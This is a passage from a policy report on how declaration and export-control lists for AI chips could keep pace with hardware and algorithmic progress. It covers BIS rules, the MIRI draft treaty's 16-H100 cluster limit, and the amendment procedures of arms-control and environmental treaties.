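The last two rows show why nuclear limits last so much longer. Even with the crude method of counting centrifuges, a tenfold margin would last about 28 years at the European rate of improvement. Counting SWU is better still, because the enrichment needed for a bomb stays about the same. Computing capacity is the natural equivalent of SWU, but it lacks this stability because a given number of operations trains a better model every year.

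A gap in the list is worse than a limit that is too high, because a buyer can keep adding hardware that the list doesn't cover. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates total growth at tenfold a year, multiplying the growth in computing per dollar, investment and algorithms. If the list missed a new type of chip, and purchases of that chip grew as fast as the industry, a tenfold margin would last one year.

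The rate also depends on what the hardware is used for. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A limit set in TPP would not capture this improvement either.

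### A limit of 16 H100s

The most detailed proposal for a declaration list of AI hardware is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at MIRI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, restricts some AI research and keeps large groups of chips in monitored buildings.

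Governments would have to declare every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a TPP of 253,184) or more memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count together if they are in the same place, are in servers linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold.

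Which test is stricter depends on the chip. The computing test would allow sixteen H200s, but the memory test allows only nine. For Rubins, the computing test is stricter and allows only a single chip.

The cluster limit supports separate limits on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. Training runs of up to 10²² FLOP would need no permission, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and larger runs would be illegal. The ceiling for further training of existing models would be 10²³ FLOP.

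Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster could therefore easily exceed the lower limit, but would have to run for much longer to exceed the upper one. Newer chips with the same total TPP could reach 10²⁴ in a year by using 4-bit arithmetic, which would double their operations per second.

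These figures give a rough value for M. In six months, 16 H100s can perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft's upper limit is four times that. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art when the researchers wrote, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or twelve times what the 16 H100s can perform. The next table shows how long each margin would last.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Until a hidden six-month run matches 10²⁴ FLOP of 2025 training | Until it matches DeepSeek-V3 |
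|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 months | 27 months |
| 6-fold | 9 months | 17 months |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 10 months |

DeepSeek-V3 was not a catastrophically dangerous model, so the real margin may be larger. The draft sets its upper limit below the level its authors think dangerous, partly to leave room for better algorithms. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

They also assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, and concede that the size of cluster needing monitoring would shrink at the same rate. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year and about 2 after two. They mention that the limit might need to drop to 8, but at their assumed rate that cut would offset less than eight months of algorithmic progress. They write that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.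 They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Even this may be optimistic. A month after the draft appeared, Scher himself wrote in the MIRI post on catch-up progress that he expected twentyfold progress, considerably more than he had initially thought. At that rate, the limit would have to fall below a single H100 within a year.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance would shrink a tenfold margin to 1.4 almost at once, leaving officials less than four months to respond at threefold annual growth. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the cluster limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept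 it.

Lowering the limit also helps only if inspectors can find the smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the search for hidden hardware is the first part of such an agreement to fail as the limit falls. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues expect that groups of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find, so their limit is already too low for inspectors to be confident of enforcing it.

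### When would ordinary hardware cross the limits?

Lower limits also cover more harmless hardware, and ordinary hardware is getting closer to them as it improves. The US control list already covers some general-purpose processors. CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that three processors from the American company Tachyum, and Tesla's D1 chip, may need a full licence for export to China. Another 13, all from Intel's Xeon range for servers, may need an expedited licence. BIS probably didn't mean to control such processors, but their designers have been adding circuits for AI arithmetic.

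Whether a processor crosses the limit can depend on which clock speed the exporter uses to calculate its TPP. CSET multiplies the operations each core can do per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed, and notes that BIS has not said which clock speed to use. Intel's Xeon 6980P, from 2024, has 128 cores that can each do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. Its TPP is about 4,200 at its base speed of 2 gigahertz, below the main threshold of 4,800, but about 6,700 at the 3.2 gigahertz that all its cores can reach together. The largest server processors are therefore crossing the threshold now, and CSET expects more to follow.

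Laptops are much further below the threshold. Microsoft's standard for an "AI PC" requires 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is a TPP of 320. Even if laptop chips improved as fast as AI accelerators, they would take almost six years to reach 4,800.

Nvidia's best gaming cards crossed that threshold in 2022. Its second-best card of the current generation, the RTX 5080, came out in January 2025 with a TPP of about 3,600, up from 3,100 for the equivalent card of 2022. That is growth of about 7 per cent a year, compared with about 11 per cent for the top card. If the second-best card improved at a rate between those two, it would cross the threshold between late 2027 and mid-2029. The US list would then cover a much more common product, unless BIS raised the threshold or exempted gaming cards.

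The MIRI draft sets a far higher limit, 16 H100-equivalents, because it counts whole clusters. Its definition of an AI chip can include hardware built for other purposes, so gaming cards could count. A building would need 38 RTX 5090s, Nvidia's top gaming card, to exceed the limit. A film-effects studio might have that many, but a household wouldn't. If the limit fell to a third of its value each year, 13 cards would be enough after one year, 5 after two and 2 after three.

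No one has published a count of the declarations the draft would produce, but a rough estimate is possible. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, about 3.4 million of the world's 20 million leading AI chips belong neither to the big companies whose holdings Epoch AI has traced nor to owners in China. If those chips are in clusters of 100 to 1,000, there are between 3,400 and 34,000 clusters. By comparison, the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The draft would also require governments to update their registers every 90 days.

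The number of declarations would rise sharply once the limit reached a single gaming card. Nvidia has said that more than 100 million of its RTX cards are in use. If one in a hundred were powerful enough, owners would have to make about a million declarations, nearly all of them about computer games. With cards improving as the limit falls, a single card would reach the limit after about three years at threefold algorithmic progress and two years at sixfold. One card could not yet do anything dangerous by then. Officials would have lowered the limit that far only to keep their original margin. Better algorithms and faster cards would let a single card do the work of the twelvefold larger run after about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. Barnett gives that kind of case, in which one consumer card can train a catastrophically dangerous model, as an example of when governing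 AI through hardware would probably stop being feasible.

A declaration list therefore can't rely on ever more frequent revisions. Each lower limit brings in more ordinary owners and fewer suspicious ones than the last, and after a handful of revisions, lowering it again is no longer useful.

### What the formula leaves out

The biggest unknown is M, because nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model. Barnett warns that governments may learn where the threshold was only after someone crosses it. If M is already below 1, no revision schedule helps. Above 1, moderate errors in M do limited harm because the formula uses its logarithm. At sixfold growth, a margin of 3 lasts about 7 months, a margin of 10 about 15 months, and a margin of 100 about 31 months.

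That could happen suddenly, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a few, and that the parameters of the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte. A cluster just below the draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes could hold one of these models. The formula applies only while every dangerous model still has to be trained. If a developer released a dangerous model, or a thief stole one, small undeclared clusters could run it immediately.

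M also holds only if a violator has a single hidden cluster. Twelve clusters, each just under the limit, together have enough capacity to remove a twelvefold margin on the first day. Training across separate sites is slower and harder, but developers are getting better at it. The draft bans networks of small clusters for this purpose. Barnett suggests internet providers could look for the traffic these networks produce, although a skilled operator might disguise it.

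The formula treats r as constant, but r may change if AI systems take over more of the research. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), AI that outperforms the best human experts makes research ten times as fast as AI that can only automate programming does, given the same amount of computing. If nothing slows development, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from the lower level to the higher one and about 3 months to get the rest of the way. An official who estimated r during the first year would set a revision interval far too long for the second year.

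### If hardware stopped improving

A halt to hardware progress would help some entries more than others. If companies stopped releasing new chips, a list of named models would stay complete. A limit on the number of chips would become outdated only as algorithms improved, so if they improved sixfold a year, a tenfold margin would last 1.3 years instead of 1.0. Gaming cards would stop getting closer to the limits. A limit on total capacity would not directly benefit, because it already accounts for faster chips.

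Freezing the world's computing capacity might help a lot indirectly, since researchers need computing power to develop better algorithms. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. On that assumption, a freeze would remove one reason for research to speed up, but the research would continue.

Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest a larger effect. If much of the past improvement came from methods that work better at larger scales, it depended on developers using more computing every year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if computing had not grown. If a freeze reduced r from 6 to 1.6, a tenfold margin would last 4.9 years. Officials who needed six months for a revision could then wait more than four years between limits.

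That may be too hopeful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers may have favoured methods suited to large scales because they expected to have more computing power each year. If they expected a fixed amount, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Those methods would make a hidden cluster more dangerous, so both MIRI proposals restrict research as well as hardware. Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

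## How could a list be written and amended so that it stays current?

Few governments could replace a limit every nine months or so. Officials can try to decide faster or write the list so that it needs fewer decisions. Export control agencies and the drafters of arms control and environmental treaties have tried both.

### Limits that change on set dates

Officials set a scheduled threshold's future values in advance, and the number then changes on the chosen dates unless somebody stops it. The threshold therefore changes even when the government is too busy or divided to act, whereas an ordinary list would keep the old number.

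BIS scheduled increases to a transistor limit in its January 2025 rule for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry must presume that any logic chip it makes with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, falls under paragraph a of entry 3A090. One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the packaged chip has few enough transistors. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre, then adds the results. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, ArentFox Schiff gives limits of 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. Taken literally, that wording returns the limit to 30 billion in 2028, which BIS can hardly have intended.

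The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose transistor count because foundries can check it. BIS explained that a customer might misstate a chip's performance and that a contract might bar the foundry from studying the design. A foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS decided this threshold was too high, since chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful.

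This schedule is a forecast, and it looks too slow. It raises the limit from 30 to 40 billion transistors in four years, or about 7 per cent a year. By Apple's figures, its basic laptop chip went from 16 billion transistors in late 2020 to 28 billion in the spring of 2024, or about 17 per cent a year. At that pace, an ordinary laptop chip would pass 40 billion in 2026, more than two years before the limit reaches that number. Apple is on BIS's list of approved designers, so the limit doesn't affect it, but it could affect a smaller company with a similar product.

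Officials could reduce the risk by treating each date as a default that they can cancel. The 2002 computer threshold might have done less harm if the increase had depended on the new servers going on sale. But companies plan around dates, and frequent changes would make a schedule less useful to them. BIS has already moved one date in the same part of the foundry rule. According to PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies* (2026), BIS extended designers' deadline to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026, in a rule that took effect six days before the old deadline.

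BIS also changed the foundry rule before the first scheduled increase. Under the November 2026 rule, the transistor count no longer helps designers if they or their parent companies are based in China, certain other countries of concern or five newly restricted countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the target as Chinese-owned front companies in South-East Asia that split designs to stay below the limit and had Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. The count remains in the rule for other designers, and the 2027 increase probably still applies to them, since the National Law Review mentions no change to the later limits. The schedule allowed for growth in the transistor counts of ordinary chips but did not address customers who designed their chips to stay below the limit.

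A declaration list would need a threshold that falls on a set schedule, because better algorithms make small clusters more capable. Governments might accept a series of cuts in one negotiation even if they would resist each cut separately. They would still have to guess how fast algorithms will improve over the next several years.

### Limits tied to a benchmark

The AI Diffusion Rule included a threshold that would have adjusted itself. Its entry 4E091 controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. The entry applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but BIS exempted models that were less powerful than the best published one. Whenever someone published a stronger model, the control would have covered less, without any amendment.

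The exemption made sense for a control list, since a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can download something equally good. Nobody tested it, because BIS never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight confirm that the November 2026 rule removed entry 4E091.

Officials would have struggled to decide which published model was the most powerful. In January 2025 the obvious candidate by computing used in training was Meta's Llama 3.1, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That was below the fixed threshold of 10²⁶, so the threshold alone would have determined which models needed a licence. But DeepSeek-V3, published a few weeks earlier, matched or beat Llama on many tests with less than a tenth of the computing. Officials would have chosen a different benchmark model depending on whether they ranked models by computing or by ability.

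John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the US House of Representatives' committee on China, proposed a similar idea for chips in 2025. Under his "rolling technical threshold", American companies could sell chips to China only if they were at most slightly better than those China mass-produces. If the benchmark were Huawei's Ascend 910C, with a TPP of about 12,800, and "slightly better" meant 10 per cent, the limit would be about 14,000. The H20 would be well below it, and the H100 and H200 above it.

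That limit could also fall. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, would have a TPP of about 8,000, according to specifications the company announced in September 2025. The 910C scores higher because it combines two large dies. Officials would have to decide which chip counted and estimate how many Huawei could make, which is partly secret. Huawei's announcements would also have some influence over an American limit. Intelligence estimates and independent tests could reduce this problem, but officials would still have to make a judgement each time the benchmark changed.

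A benchmark based on availability loosens controls as more powerful models are released, which is unsafe for a list meant to prevent a catastrophe. If a company had published a dangerous model, entry 4E091 would have stopped controlling every other model that was no more powerful. A safer benchmark would track improvements in algorithms. Each year, an inspecting body could measure how much computing it takes to reach a fixed test score, then lower the limit in proportion. Current estimates of the annual improvement range from threefold to sixtyfold, so governments would probably argue about the index as much as they now argue about the limit.

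### Should a threshold follow the frontier?

In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" that kept it a couple of generations ahead, but now needed as large a lead as possible. That goal favours leaving the threshold fixed, because the best chip a buyer can get without a licence then stays the same while the best chip in the world improves. In December 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons proposed a bill to keep the limits on chips for China unchanged for 30 months.

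Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, defended a moving threshold in July 2025, when the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. He said China would not get America's best, second-best or third-best chips, but that the United States wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology. On this view, if the limit never rises, Huawei takes the Chinese market and uses the revenue to develop its next chips.

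The government has not written that movement into its rules. In January 2026, it introduced a ceiling of 21,000 TPP for easier review of chip sales to China. That was 35 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip at the time, but only 15 per cent after Rubin came out. A policy of selling older chips therefore becomes stricter every year unless officials amend it. The limit of 12 million TPP for data centres is also fixed. Morrison Foerster recommend that companies consider commenting on it before the consultation closes in January 2027.

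People who want to regulate AI models have had the same dispute about training thresholds. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ training operations by the end of 2028. A threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would instead catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued for thresholds that move, because the relationship between computing power and risk keeps changing.

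These forecasts are a good argument against a fixed limit if officials must spend time on every covered model, but they don't show that a model becomes safe once larger ones exist. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that developers with the most computing will usually discover dangerous abilities first, and that others will reach them later as costs fall. If so, a threshold that follows the frontier would still give governments early warning and some time to prepare. It would not stop the others from catching up, which is why Scher and his colleagues at MIRI want limits that fall as algorithms improve.

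The dispute is easier to settle for a particular list than in general, because the answer depends on the list's purpose. An old chip loses value in a race with a rival but not for a fixed task such as designing a weapon. Even governments concerned only with the race can disagree about how far ahead to stay, as Sullivan and Lutnick did. A government concerned with both the race and such fixed tasks could set a fixed or falling limit for reports and a rising one for licences.

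### Describing what a chip is for

The nuclear phrase "especially designed or prepared" is a poor fit for chips, which have many ordinary buyers. American export law uses a similar phrase, "specially designed", which the regulations have defined in two steps since October 2013. The first step covers an item whose properties are "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance in an entry. The second releases some parts, including many that do the same job as an uncontrolled part already in production. This definition helps officials sort aircraft parts, for instance, but its first step usually needs a performance figure, so it could make a TPP threshold more precise but couldn't replace one.

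The foundry rule avoids the difficulty of proving a chip's purpose by presuming it. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule presumes both that the chip is classified under 3A090 and that it is designed or marketed for data centres. This wording should last, since a faster chip made in 2030 will still be a logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or newer process.

A broadly written list also catches products it wasn't aimed at. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* notes that 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about ten years old and also produce chips for phones, televisions and cars. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) reports that after the November 2026 rule, TSMC held back shipments to both Chinese and other designers while it checked them, though TSMC has not confirmed this. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens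 China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that Chinese designers without an American licence will mostly have to use much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes.

BIS can reply that designers with a good record can avoid the presumption. Its first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and the Taiwanese phone-chip designer MediaTek. But officials then have to keep this list current as well, since start-ups appear and approved companies can change owners.

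A maker's purpose is also a poor guide to what a buyer will do. In late 2023, press reports described Chinese workshops moving the processors and memory from RTX 4090 cards, which Nvidia had designed and sold for games, onto new boards with coolers suited to servers. Purpose-based wording is therefore more useful for narrowing a numerical entry, as the data-centre test does in 3A090, than for replacing it.

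### Changing the list faster

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits without ratifying a new agreement. A government proposes an adjustment at least six months before a meeting. If the members can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries taking part. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after official notification. In September 2007 the members adopted an adjustment that brought forward the phase-out of a group of refrigerants by about ten years, and the adjustment took effect the following May.

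The members have always agreed on adjustments without a vote, but the voting rule still matters because a government that knows it can lose has a reason to bargain. Members can adjust the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, but they need an amendment to add a new group. In October 2016 they agreed on an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons, another group of refrigerants. It came into force in 2019 and binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States ratified it in 2022.

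An AI treaty with the same division could lower a TPP limit in about a year but might take several years to add a new kind of hardware. In the American rules, the longest gaps involved memory and rented computing, which the first rule didn't cover. A treaty would need a broad definition of AI hardware from the start, so that officials could handle most unexpected developments by changing a numerical limit.

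Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can add a chemical to its lists, called schedules, by a simplified procedure. A change passes if the convention's Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. An approved change takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of the approval.

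Countries had never used the procedure to add a chemical before attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals that October, and Russia made its own proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, the Russian one in a reduced form. They took effect in June 2020, nearly 20 months after the first proposal.

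The full lag was far longer. Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet chemist, had revealed the Novichok programme in 1992 and published chemical structures in 2008. Some governments preferred not to discuss them, partly because a public list entry would tell other states what to make. The simplified procedure helped only after an attack had made silence pointless. Even then, the procedure took more than 15 months, which is how long a tenfold margin would last if algorithms improved sixfold a year. Secrecy is less of an obstacle for AI chips because manufacturers advertise their specifications.

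The emergency power in the MIRI draft would be much faster because one official could change the cluster limit at once, though the change would lapse without American and Chinese consent. Most other governments would have little say over a limit that could suddenly require them to declare and monitor private data centres. They may find that hard to accept, although a change that lapses by default is less of a threat than one that stays. The draft could also restrict how far the official can move the limit, for example by allowing them to halve it but not abolish it.

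National courts may also resist delegation. In 2006 an American appeals court held that the Montreal Protocol members' decisions on exemptions for a pesticide were not enforceable in American courts. The court was concerned that if they were, Congress might be handing lawmaking power to an international body. A legislature could reduce the problem by writing the permitted range into national law in advance and letting the treaty body choose a number within it.

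A government acting alone can change a list fastest. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected entry 3A090 on 14 February 2025, 29 days after the foundry rule. According to the bureau, the November 2026 rule lets the commerce secretary designate more countries whose imports of advanced chips need a licence, after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. No comparable power covers the TPP limits, but with one, officials could presumably raise or lower them within a set range.

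### When every member has a veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main forum for coordinating controls on dual-use goods, works by consensus, so any of its 42 members, including Russia, can block an addition to the common list. Members have continued to agree on smaller changes since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Western governments say Russia has blocked important ones. Two of the places that matter most for AI chips are not members: China, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading accelerators.

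Consensus helps because governments are more likely to enforce controls they have agreed to. It also keeps exporters in one member country from losing sales to competitors in another, which can happen when only some members adopt a control.

From 2023 onwards, several governments, including those of Spain, France, the Netherlands and Britain, decided they could not wait and added items such as quantum computers and chip-making tools to their national lists. In September 2024 the United States adopted a similar set, with an exemption for exports to countries that had equivalent controls. The European Union then had a different problem, because a company could need a licence in one member state but not in another.

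The European Commission updated the EU's common control list on 8 September 2025. Earlier updates had followed decisions in Wassenaar and similar groups. This one also included controls on quantum technology, chip-making equipment and some advanced computing chips, which EU governments had supported in Wassenaar but Russia had blocked. The Commission made the change by delegated act, a procedure that lets the European Parliament or the member states' governments object but does not require them to pass a law. The update took effect on 15 November, about ten weeks later.

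| Procedure | Who can block a change | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | Normally at least 12 months from the proposal |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | More than a third of those voting, if a member objects | Nearly 20 months from the proposal, in 2018–20 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Any member | 15 months from the decision to US law, for the 2021 computer threshold |
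| EU dual-use list | European Parliament or member states' governments | About 10 weeks from the Commission's decision, in 2025 |
| US entry 3A090 | No other country | 29 days from the rule, for the 2025 correction |
| MIRI draft's emergency power | United States or China, after 30 days | Immediate |

The times are measured from different starting points, and the ten weeks exclude the years the EU's new controls spent stalled in Wassenaar. But the faster procedures all require agreement from fewer governments. That is less of a drawback for AI chips than it would be for common machine tools, since companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply most of the important technology. A small group of governments could maintain an effective control list, but it would be of little use for declarations, which also have to cover the states the group is worried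 about.

The United States can also avoid the veto by applying its own rules to foreign products. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that the December 2024 rule covered some foreign-made chip-making tools because American technology was used to produce them. For certain tools, even a tiny share of American content is enough for the rule to apply. This approach works while manufacturers depend on American technology, but it gives them a reason to find other suppliers.

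### Listing the tools instead

A government could focus less on the chips and more on the machines that make them, which change more slowly. ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machine of 2021 could process 160 silicon wafers an hour, and its 2024 model could process 220, an increase of about 11 per cent a year. That is close to the rate for European centrifuges. ASML sold 44 of these lithography machines in 2024, few enough for inspectors to keep track of each one, while companies sell millions of accelerators a year.

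The descriptions can last longer too. The Wassenaar list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. That entry covers both ASML's earlier extreme ultraviolet machines and its newest type, because both use light of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship either to China.

But the entry missed ASML's older immersion machines, which use light of exactly 193 nanometres, just above its limit. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC used such machines to make a 7-nanometre phone processor for Huawei by printing each layer in several steps. The processor went on sale in August 2023. That autumn, the United States and the Netherlands tightened controls on immersion machines, based on how accurately a machine lines up successive layers. Chinese buyers had time to stock up before the Dutch restrictions fully applied. China's share of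 ASML's machine sales rose from about a seventh in 2022 to about two-fifths in 2024.

BIS has revised its tool controls about as often as its chip controls, with major changes in October 2023 and December 2024. This weakens the case for tools, though the revisions had different causes. Mondaq says the 2023 additions were apparently meant to match new Japanese and Dutch restrictions. In December 2024 BIS added 24 types of equipment, with the stated aim of limiting China's ability to make advanced chips and the tools that produce them. Both times, governments were mainly extending controls to more existing equipment. A list that covered the whole production line from the start might have needed much less revision.

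Tool controls also leave China other ways to get computing power. A Chinese company can still rent computing abroad or buy smuggled chips, and a factory can keep using the machines it already has, though they will need parts and servicing. Chinese-made tools could eventually weaken the controls. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet made working chips.

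A declaration list could cover that machine even if China never imported another part. It could require states to report any factory that builds lithography machines or their light sources, much as Annex I covers the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes. The entry could use the nuclear phrase "especially designed or prepared", because a 13.5-nanometre light source of that power has almost no other use. Inspectors would learn from these reports where new chips could come from, but they would still need a separate list to find existing chips.
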